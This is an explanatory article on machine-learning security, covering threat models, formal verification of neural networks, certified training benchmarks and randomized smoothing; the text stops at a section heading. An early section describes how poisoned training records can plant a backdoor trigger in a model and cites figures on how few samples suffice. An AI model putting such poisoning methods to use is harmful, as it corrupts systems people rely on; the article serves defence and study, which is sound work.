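# Training-time defences and verification methods for the security of machine learning models

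## What does it mean to verify the security of a learned model?

Machine learning produces software, called a model, whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Models now help to read medical scans, filter spam, watch networks for intruders and run chatbots, and in each case somebody can gain from making the model fail.

A model is secure to the extent that it learned what its makers intended, behaves correctly on inputs prepared by an attacker, and does not reveal secrets from its training data. Training-time defences change the data, the objective or the training procedure to make the model more secure. Verification methods aim to produce a certificate, which is a guarantee that a stated property holds against every attack of a stated kind, either with certainty or with a stated level of confidence.

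### Where a model's behaviour comes from

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2019) gives the example of a clinic that wants to predict a patient's risk of diabetes from age and weight. The clinic collects the records of past patients, each labelled "at risk" or "healthy". Its model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It may have three parameters or many millions.

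Training starts from arbitrary parameters and adjusts them repeatedly by stochastic gradient descent. In each round, the program computes the model's answers for a small batch of patients and uses a loss function to measure how far those answers are from the labels. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough rounds, the answers fit the labels well.

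Nobody in the loop writes down what diabetes risk is. A programmer can check every line of code, find no mistake, and still not know whether the model will give a sensible answer for a 61-year-old who weighs 58 kg. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, define a bug as behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning its intended functionality. The clinic's model has no specification apart from its examples, which don't establish the right answer for any other patient. Steinhardt (2017), in *Provably Secure Machine Learning*, contrasts traditional software, which engineers design to be secure, with learned systems, which have no explicit design to analyse.

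Standard software testing metrics do not help much either. Engineers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run, but a single prediction runs nearly every line of a model's code, because the logic is in the parameters. Papernot (2018), in an earlier keynote report also titled *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, makes this point and gives an example of a different problem. An insurer's model sorts applicants into high cancer risk, high diabetes risk and low risk. Even if the model had learned perfectly, it would have to put an applicant who is merely nearsighted into one of these three classes, because it has no other output.

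### One attack on each property

An attacker who can add records to the clinic's database can poison the training data, which means corrupting it to change what the model learns. Crude poisoning makes the model worse for everybody, and the clinic would probably notice. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. To create one, the attacker might add invented patients who are plainly at risk but labelled "healthy", all with recorded weights ending in .37 kg. A model flexible enough to pick up the pattern will handle ordinary patients well but label anyone whose weight ends in .37 kg "healthy".

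An attacker may need to poison only a small number of records. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, an analysis of earlier experiments, estimates that it takes roughly 200 to 400 poisoned samples to compromise an image classifier, whether the training set holds 10,000 images or a million. In a set of a million, 200 samples are 0.02 per cent of the data, and one insider could add them over several weeks.

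Attackers who cannot change the training data can still choose the inputs they submit. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. A model with only two inputs, age and weight, gives an attacker little to alter, though a patient near the boundary could cross it by taking a kilogram off their weight. An image has thousands of numbers that can be adjusted at once. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with over 99 per cent confidence, and an altered copy that it labels a race car with equal confidence. The two differ by at most 0.0078 in any pixel, which is two brightness steps out of 255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

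An attack on secrecy can succeed without changing the training data or the model's answers. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. This works because models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones. The attacker submits a person's record, notes the model's confidence, and compares it with that of similar models trained with and without that record. If the model was trained on the general population, learning that someone's record was included may be harmless. But *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. Showing that a person's record was used to train that model reveals that the person has cancer.

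### Threat models

A certificate covers only the attacks allowed by its threat model, which states what the attacker can see and change, and by how much. For the clinic, the threat model might assume that the attacker knows all the parameters, can misstate a patient's weight by up to 2 kg, and cannot alter the training records. If any of these three assumptions changes, the guarantee has to be established again.

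*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker may only be able to submit queries and read the answers. Black-box attacks are more practical, but guarantees usually assume a white-box attacker because insiders leak models and, as Papernot notes, an outsider with enough queries can build a working copy and search it for weaknesses. For poisoning, the threat model has to state how many records the attacker controls and how much they can alter each one. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) separates bounded attackers, who can alter existing records by a limited amount, from unbounded ones, who can inject whatever they like.

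### Papernot's policy

In talks in 2018 and 2019, Papernot offered an informal four-part policy that the clinic's model would have to meet to be fully secure. First, the system must be implemented correctly, for instance without numerical instabilities. Second, it must solve its task, which means predicting correctly on all valid inputs. Third, it must solve only that task, so it can contain no backdoor or other corrupted logic. Fourth, its behaviour must reflect no private information from the training data.

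Only the privacy requirement had a formal definition. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the probability of any outcome of training, which makes privacy a claim that someone can prove or refute. Papernot wrote that nobody knew how to state the other requirements precisely and unambiguously.

Differential privacy is easier to specify than correctness because it compares a training procedure with itself, once with a record and once without, and does not require knowing the right answer for any patient. "Correct on all valid inputs" requires both the right answers and a description of the valid inputs, and people use machine learning largely because they cannot supply these. The set of natural images, for example, is hard to define, even though a range of pixel values easily defines the set of all images. "Only the task" is harder still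 to specify, because it requires a description of everything the model should not do.

Researchers have since formalised parts of the security side. The most common formal requirement is that no input change below a certain size alters the model's answer, which Papernot calls a toy policy in his slides. VNN-LIB is now a standard notation for logical statements about a network's inputs and outputs, and a yearly competition for verifiers has run since 2020. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists what VNN-LIB still cannot express, including any property that involves several networks at once. It therefore cannot express a direct comparison between a model trained on clean data and one trained on poisoned data.

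### Testing, audits, certificates and proofs

Testing means running the model on a set of cases and counting failures. Suppose the clinic tests its model on 10,000 patients it held back from training and finds 300 errors. The 3% error rate is useful for predicting how the model will perform on ordinary patients, who aren't trying to be misclassified, but an attacker can choose an input that causes a failure and needs only one, whether it is among the 300 or one the test missed. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that finding *n* failures shows that at least *n* exist, while security requires knowing that at most *n* exist.

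An audit replaces the random cases with a measured attack. It can refute a security claim or bound it from one side, but a failed attack does not rule out a better one. Kohli and colleagues report that many models which looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0 per cent accuracy under stronger ones. An audit's result also depends on the measure used. When Knolle and colleagues audited medical classifiers, membership inference looked close to guessing on average across all records but worked almost perfectly against some individual patients.

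Statistical certification uses random samples to bound a model's failure rate. If 1,000 independent draws from a known distribution produce no failures, then with 95 per cent confidence the failure rate under that distribution is below about 0.3 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in at least 95 per cent of such tests. This bounds only the average failure rate, and an attacker can search for the rare inputs on which the model fails. A certificate therefore needs a further argument that connects the rate to the worst case. Randomized smoothing provides one by making the model's answer a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

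A formal proof uses the model's formula to show that a property holds for every input in a declared range, with no confidence level attached. A method that searches for such proofs is sound if every property it confirms is true, and complete if, given enough time, it confirms every true property.

A fragment of a network can show both. Let *d* be a patient's weight minus a reference weight, in tens of kilograms, ranging from −1 to 1. One unit of the network computes max(0, *d*), which is positive for patients above the reference weight, and another computes max(0, −*d*), which is positive for those below it. The alarm score is their sum. The clinic wants a proof that the score never exceeds 1.5. This is true because the sum equals the absolute value of *d*, which is at most 1.

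A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The method is sound because the true score cannot leave that range, so a proof that the score stays below 2.5 would be valid. But the limit here is 1.5, and the method returns no verdict even though the property is true, which makes it incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explanations for neural networks, calls this outcome a "don't know" state. It occurs here because the method does not account for the fact that a patient cannot be too heavy and too light at once.

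A complete method takes that fact into account by splitting the problem into two cases. If *d* is zero or more, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1. If *d* is zero or less, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1. The score is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds. The drawback is the number of cases, which may exceed a billion with 30 units that can each be on or off.

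### What a guarantee can be about

Guarantees also differ in what they cover, and people easily mistake one kind for another. The narrowest kind covers a single input, for example by guaranteeing that misstating one patient's weight by up to 2 kg cannot change the model's answer. The 2 kg is the perturbation radius, the largest change that the certificate covers. Goodfellow and Papernot observed that the verifiers of their day offered only this kind of guarantee, and that nobody can list in advance all the inputs that will need one. Researchers commonly report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with such a proof, but each new patient still needs a new proof.

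A guarantee about a finished model covers every input in a region. For example, if the clinic adds blood sugar as an input, the guarantee could be that a higher reading never lowers the risk score for any adult between 40 and 150 kg. The proof does not depend on how the parameters were obtained.

Verifying a training procedure instead means asking whether an attacker who alters any ten records could change the answer for this patient. A proof must follow the effect of the alteration through every step of training. Sosnin and colleagues do this by bounding the set of all parameters that training could reach. Differential privacy is also a property of the training procedure, and it holds for any dataset. Papernot left open whether a security guarantee should do the same or depend on both the procedure and the data, since some datasets are harder to learn robustly than others.

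The last thing to verify is the record of one training run. Proof of training is evidence that a given model came from a stated procedure run on stated data. A supplier can describe an excellent procedure and ship a model produced another way, so this evidence is used to connect a guarantee about the procedure to the file the clinic received. It does not make the model accurate or robust.

None of these can replace another. A model trained on wrong labels may give the same wrong answer for every weight within 2 kg, and a verifier that checks only whether the answer stays constant will certify it.

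### Why training and proof go together

A defence without a proof of security remains open to new attacks. Steinhardt's slides give a history of this for images. Defensive distillation was introduced in 2015 and shown to be insecure in 2016, and a whole series of detection methods was found to fail in 2017. Vassilev and colleagues still describe many advances in defence as empirical, adopted because they seem to work in practice.

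On a model trained without a defence, a verifier often returns no result, because its bounds are too loose or its search takes too long. Steinhardt reported in 2017 that Reluplex, a complete verifier, needed between one second and four hours per check on networks of 300 units. Complete methods have improved greatly since then, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods. But splitting into cases still takes a lot of computation, and the faster methods still give loose bounds.

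The solution is to change the model until a quick proof succeeds. Suppose the two units in the clinic's fragment have adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, both 1 at the start. The quick bound on the score is then *a* + *b* = 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. Because this bound is a simple formula in the parameters, training can reduce it in the same way it reduces the loss. With a penalty for any excess over 1.5, training might settle at *a* = *b* = 0.7. The bound is then 1.4, so a single addition proves that the score stays within the limit.

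This is a small example of certified training, and it also shows a drawback. A patient 10 kg above the reference weight used to score 1.0 and now scores 0.7, so the model has become less sensitive to something that may matter. The original model had no fault, so the clinic gave up that sensitivity only to obtain a proof. Real networks usually do have adversarial examples, and certified training also removes some of them.

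Differential privacy also pairs a training-time defence with a proof. Training limits each record's influence on the gradient and adds random noise, and the proof depends on both. Without them there would be no guarantee to prove, even if the finished model seemed to leak nothing under attack.

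## Can a proof show that small input changes never change a classifier's answer?

A proof can show this for one input at a time, if the changes are small enough. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly, and an attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by up to two steps out of 255. In Kohli and colleagues' example, a change of this size made a classifier label a sloth as a race car. The classifier is locally robust at that photograph if it gives the same label to every altered copy the attacker could make.

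A proof has to cover all the altered copies of an input at once, because there are too many to test one by one. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Even an attacker who only moves each number up or down by the maximum allowed amount can make 2^3072 copies of a single photograph.

### Robustness as a minimisation

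A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the highest-scoring class. The original input is *x*₀, its correct class is *y* and the perturbation radius is ε. The attacker may change each number in *x*₀ by at most ε, so the permitted inputs form a box centred on *x*₀. For any wrong class *i*, the margin is the score of *y* minus the score of *i*. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the problem as finding the smallest margin over all wrong classes and all inputs in the box. If that minimum is above zero, the classifier is robust at *x*₀.

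Only the sign of the minimum margin matters. A single input with a negative margin disproves robustness, and any lower bound above zero proves it, even if it is far below the true minimum.

Computing the sign exactly is hard. Most of the networks in this section consist of layers of weighted sums followed by rectified linear units (ReLUs), where ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). For such networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is fast, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

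One member of that family is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". A network can encode this problem with an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if a true-or-false assignment violates the example clause and 0 if it satisfies it. For each variable *v*, the expression ReLU(*v*) − ReLU(2*v* − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the property being checked can exclude intermediate values. An input that makes all these outputs zero is a solution to the formula, so a verifier that always answered quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. The answers are known,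 so the benchmark is useful for catching bugs in verifiers.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a verifier can still succeed on many networks that people want to check. Verifiers try to do this using lower bounds.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the lower bound that takes the least computation. It carries a range for every number forward through the network, and the ranges at each layer form a box. A layer with weights *W* and offsets *b* moves the centre of the box from *x*₀ to *Wx*₀ + *b* and multiplies its half-widths by |*W*|, the matrix of the weights' absolute values. Applying ReLU to both ends of each range gives the ranges that enter the next layer, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the scores.

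An example network has two inputs, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, each of which can change by up to 0.2 in either direction. Its hidden units are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), and the margin is their sum minus 1.5. At the original input both units output 1, so the margin is 0.5.

Over the box, *x*₁ runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and *x*₂ from −0.2 to 0.2. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ therefore run from 0.6 to 1.4, and ReLU leaves these ranges unchanged. The sum of the units is at least 1.2, so the margin is at least −0.3. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't show whether the classifier's answer can change within the box.

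As with the clinic's alarm score, the bound is too pessimistic because the two units cannot reach their extremes together. One falls to 0.6 only when *x*₂ is 0.2, and the other does so only when *x*₂ is −0.2. Interval calculations ignore this connection at every layer, so the bounds become looser through a deep network.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps the connection by bounding the margin with a linear function of the inputs, working backwards from the output. In the example, the margin starts as the sum of the two units minus 1.5. Both units have positive inputs everywhere in the box, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Substituting gives (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 1.5, where the *x*₂ terms cancel to leave 2*x*₁ − 1.5. Since *x*₁ is at least 0.8, the margin is at least 0.1, and the classifier is robust on this box.

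The substitution needs more care when a unit's input *z* can be negative or positive. If *z* runs from *l* below zero to *u* above it, ReLU(*z*) has a bend inside the range, and no single line matches it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, enclose it between two lines:

α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

Any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. To bound the margin from below, the verifier uses the lower line for a unit that adds to the margin and the upper line for a unit that subtracts from it.

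These lines give a tighter bound on the clinic's alarm score from the previous section, which is ReLU(*d*) + ReLU(−*d*) with *d* between −1 and 1. Intervals gave only an upper bound of 2. The upper lines for the two terms are (*d* + 1)/2 and (1 − *d*)/2, which add up to 1, so the linear method proves that the score stays below the limit of 1.5 without splitting into cases.

Li and colleagues estimate that one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. But the pass requires the bounds *l* and *u* for every hidden unit, and the tightest bounds come from running the same procedure on each unit as if it were the output. Taking *l* and *u* from intervals instead, and using the linear method only for the last step, requires less computation.

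### Branch and bound

Linear bounds sometimes fail to prove a true property. For example, if the margin is 0.6 − ReLU(*d*) + ReLU(2*d* − 1), with *d* again between −1 and 1, its true minimum is 0.1, at *d* = 0.5. Replacing ReLU(*d*) with its upper line and ReLU(2*d* − 1) with the best possible lower line, which has slope α = ¼, gives a lower bound of −0.15.

Splitting the range at *d* = 0 completes the proof, because the margin has a positive lower bound in each half. In the lower half both units output 0, so the margin is 0.6. In the upper half ReLU(*d*) equals *d*, and a lower line with α = ½ for the other unit shows that the margin is at least 0.6 − *d* + (*d* − ½) = 0.1.

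Branch and bound automates this. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved pieces, computes a linear bound on each, discards those with a positive bound and splits the rest. The proof is complete once the list is empty. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it stops with a refutation, and if time runs out, it returns no verdict.

How long the list grows depends on the choice of split. One rule in Li and colleagues' tutorial splits the input whose range, multiplied by its coefficient in the linear bound, is largest. This works for a control system with a handful of inputs, but 3,072 inputs are too many to split this way, so verifiers for larger ReLU networks split on the sign of a hidden unit's input instead. In each resulting case, that unit's ReLU is linear. The number of cases is finite, so the search must end, at least in exact arithmetic.

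The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It usually attacks the network first, because a counterexample settles the question with little computation. If the attack fails, it tries one pass of linear bounds, and it starts the full search only if that fails too.

### Adversarial training

Everything above treats the network as fixed. The best-known way to change it is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues formulated in 2018 as minimising the worst loss in each training example's box. Nobody can compute that worst loss for a large network, so the training program searches the box for an input with a high loss, using projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the input in small steps that increase the loss, and moves it back into the box whenever it leaves. The program then trains the network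 on the altered input with the correct label.

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks far better than ordinary ones, but the training doesn't prove that small input changes can never change their answers. The search for the worst input may miss it, and training then minimises a loss that is lower than the true worst-case loss.

Attacks and proofs can give widely different estimates of the same network's robustness. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a network from a published recipe for a perturbation radius of 2/255. It withstood PGD attacks on 68.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, but one pass of linear bounds certified only 50.1 per cent. The true share of robust images lies between these figures. The gap is this wide even though the training was partly designed to make verification easier.

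### Certified training

Certified training replaces the attack with a bound on the worst-case loss. If ReLU(*x*₁) replaces both hidden units in the small network above, the margin on the box is still 2*x*₁ − 1.5. But each unit now ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, so intervals alone prove that the margin is at least 0.1, with much less computation than the original network required.

Training makes changes of this sort because they lower the verified loss, which is the ordinary classification loss with each margin replaced by its lower bound. With two classes and a margin *m*, the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)). The original network's bound of −0.3 gives a verified loss of 0.85, and the altered network's bound of 0.1 gives 0.64, so gradient descent moves towards the altered network.

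Four methods use this idea in different ways.

- IBP training, which Gowal and colleagues introduced, minimises κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss, with the verified loss from intervals. Clean loss is the loss on the unaltered input. Training starts with a radius of zero and κ = 1, then gradually enlarges the box and lowers κ.
- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden units and linear bounds for the final margin. During training it can shift gradually from this verified loss to the pure interval one, with β × CROWN-IBP loss + (1 − β) × IBP loss.
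- SABR runs PGD to find a bad input and then propagates intervals over a smaller box around it, with a half-width of τε. Its loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, because the small box leaves out most of the large one.
- MTL-IBP mixes the two approaches directly, as *w* × verified loss + (1 − *w*) × adversarial loss.

At the input (1, 0), with its radius of 0.2, the losses for the two versions of the small network are as follows.

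| Loss | Original units | Both units ReLU(*x*₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| IBP, κ = 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| CROWN-IBP, κ = 0 and β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SABR, τ = 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| MTL-IBP, *w* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Adversarial training favours neither version, since both respond identically to every attack in the box. The interval-based losses favour the simpler one, though SABR and MTL-IBP do so less strongly than IBP. CROWN-IBP favours neither here because linear bounds already prove the original network robust.

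The simplification can change the network's answer outside the box. At the input (0.5, 2), the original network has a margin of 1.0, while the altered network, which does not use *x*₂, has a margin of −0.5. As with the clinic's alarm score, making the proof easier has made the network somewhat less sensitive.

SABR gives up a sound bound during training, but the certificate is still sound because a verifier checks the finished network with sound bounds, whatever loss produced the weights. Kaulen and colleagues report that interval-based methods currently give the best results, even though intervals are among the loosest bounds available.

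### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than *L* times that distance. If the margin has Lipschitz constant *L* and equals *m* at some input, it stays above zero at every input less than *m*/*L* away. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and one division.

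Each weight matrix can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a certain factor, and ReLU never stretches it, so the product of these factors is an upper bound on *L*. In an ordinary deep network, this bound is usually far too large to be useful. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore constrain every matrix to a factor of at most 1, for instance by allowing only matrices that rotate or reflect their input. Training then has to achieve large margins without steep slopes, which restricts what the network can learn.

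Distance here usually means straight-line distance. In the small network, both layers stretch distances by up to √2, so *L* is at most 2. The margin of 0.5 therefore certifies every input within 0.25 of (1, 0). This is the largest possible radius, because the margin reaches zero at (0.75, 0). The box that linear bounds proved safe has corners 0.28 away, so the certificate doesn't cover all of it. The mismatch grows with the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 box with a half-width of 2/255 has corners at a distance of 0.43, about 55 times its half-width.

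Lipschitz networks are therefore a natural choice when the threat model limits the total size of a change, and less so when it limits each pixel separately. Randomized smoothing also usually certifies robustness to changes measured by straight-line distance, but its guarantee is statistical.

### How much accuracy certified training leaves

Papers on certified training usually report one setting per method. This makes the methods hard to compare, since each can trade clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly) for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for all of each method's best trade-offs, the settings at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

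They trained CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, with all four methods. For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 training runs, which varied the learning rate, training radius, mixing weights and other settings together. During the search, they estimated certified accuracy with bounds that take little compute. They then used α,β-CROWN to check a selection of the best networks on the test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

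Besides CIFAR-10, they used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and slightly larger pictures. They list two settings per method for each comparison with earlier work. The table shows the setting with the higher certified accuracy, giving clean / certified accuracy as percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
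| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

The newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, are clearly better at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they beat IBP by more than eight points in certified accuracy and more than ten in clean accuracy. Part of the improvement over earlier papers comes from better tuning. The original SABR paper reported 28.9% clean and 20.5% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and retuning the same method raised both figures by more than eight points.

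Certified accuracy has stalled at a radius of 8/255. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP differ by less than half a point, which Kaulen and colleagues treat as noise. A 2021 paper reported 35.0 per cent with IBP, and the MTL-IBP paper reported 35.4 per cent in 2024, though the newer methods' clean accuracy is a few points higher at this radius. Kaulen has since contributed newer MTL-IBP networks to VNN-COMP. One of them reaches 83.5 per cent clean and 66.0 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255, but the best certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.5 per cent.

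Ordinary classifiers passed 99 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 several years ago. They are much larger than CNN7 and were trained on many additional images, so the comparison isn't like for like. Still, a user who wants certificates currently accepts about 16 errors per hundred unaltered images at 2/255 and more than 40 at 8/255, while the best uncertified model makes fewer than one.

Even these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by looking at results on the test images. This is common in the field, and they did it in their main study so that their numbers would be comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings, the trade-offs were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance.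 Some of the drop may instead be due to having less training data, if the networks in the repeat did not learn from the images set aside. Either way, each certificate for a test image remains valid, but certified accuracy is a less reliable predictor of how many new images will get one.

Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Checking the ten selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours on one graphics processor, and checking the SABR networks took 1,585. Each MTL-IBP network needed more than five days for 10,000 images, an average of 47 seconds per image. Networks trained with plain IBP needed about 7 seconds per image, because their training puts more emphasis on making the network verifiable with intervals.

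Images that were hard to verify took up most of that time. With a limit of 100 seconds instead of 1,000, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and the comparison between settings stayed nearly the same. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than run ever longer searches to certify a few more images.

### How far verifiers reach

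VNN-COMP gives the best view of what verifiers can do on networks their developers did not choose. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores so the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won the main track of VNN-COMP with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second in 2026 with 2,279 points, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues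 record no wrong answers from it in the main track.

A near-perfect score means only that a tool did about as well as the best tool on each benchmark. The benchmark of certifiably trained networks shows how much remains unsolved. It uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP, three CNN7 and three a wider version. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images and reached its 1,000-second time limit on 5 per cent of the images overall. For the wide network at 2/255, the share was 14.3 per cent. That network's certified accuracy is 60.3 per cent, but it would be 74.6 per cent if every unresolved image were robust.

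The benchmark uses 60 of these cases, selected to favour hard ones, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. In the competition, which allowed about six minutes per case on average, α,β-CROWN solved 38 cases, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then computes linear bounds without splitting, also found 11 counterexamples but proved no cases, so the remaining difficulty on networks like these is in the proofs.

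The tools do fairly well on ordinary image classifiers of moderate size. One benchmark uses two residual networks, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of the 200 cases within 100 seconds each, although the benchmark's designers had removed images that plain linear bounds could certify.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify because they multiply and normalise intermediate values as well as applying simple functions like ReLU. The two image transformers in the competition's robustness benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, replaced one of the standard normalisation steps with a simpler one, and set the radius of allowed input changes to just 1/255. The networks label about 60 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images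 correctly.

VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, is at the other end of the scale, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The competition includes 18 questions about it, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. These tasks are very different because a large network can still be verifiable if few of its inputs can vary. Another benchmark contains image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, some of them transformers, but only five inputs can vary, each within a small range. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of its 21 cases.

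## What can random sampling certify about a model's behaviour?

Random sampling can certify how often a model fails on inputs drawn from a known distribution. With an extra step called randomized smoothing, it can also certify that no small change to a given input alters the answer. Both guarantees are statistical, but sampling only requires running the model, so it works on networks far too large for formal proofs of robustness.

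### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, the base model. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the base model on each copy, and returns the most common prediction. The certificate applies only to the new classifier, so a user who wants the protection has to deploy that classifier rather than the base model alone.

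Most later work uses the procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out:

1. Run the base model on about 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
2. Run it on *n* fresh noisy copies and count how many get class A. Reusing the first batch would inflate the count, because A was the winner there.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound *p* on the probability that a noisy copy gets class A. The bound may be wrong with probability at most α.
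4. If *p* is above ½, return A with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise abstain.

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The radius is a straight-line distance.

Suppose σ is 0.5, α is 0.001, and the model assigns class A to all 1,000 copies. The lower bound on the probability of class A is then 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931, because if the probability were any smaller, 1,000 agreements in a row would occur less than once in 1,000 attempts. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is 2.46, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the bound rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.91, so using a hundred times as many copies increases the radius by only about 55 per cent.

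Unanimous votes are the best case. If 1 per cent of the copies disagree, 1,000 samples give a radius of 0.99 and 100,000 give just under 1.15. No number of samples would give more than 1.16, so a larger radius requires a better base model.

### Why the radius holds

An attacker who moves the image by a distance *r* also moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by *r*. If *r* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how many votes can change.

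To find the limit, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base model, one that assigns class A to a share *p* of the original cloud and loses as many of those votes as possible when the cloud moves. It loses the most when the votes for A come from the points that the move makes rarest, which lie on the side the attacker is moving away from. The worst base model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction, with class A behind it and another class ahead.

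The boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original image for the share behind it to equal *p*. If the image moves a distance *r* towards the boundary, class A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). That share stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. The certified radius is therefore *r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). In the example with 1,000 unanimous copies, the boundary is 1.23 away, and after a move of 1.0 class A still has at least 68 per cent of the vote.

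Every other base model with the same *p* does at least as well as the worst-case model, so the certificate holds whatever the network's size or design. No larger radius follows from *p* alone, because the worst-case model changes its answer just beyond the certified radius. Similar arguments work for other kinds of noise, including random changes to training labels, which *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses to defend against poisoning.

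### Preparing the base model for noise

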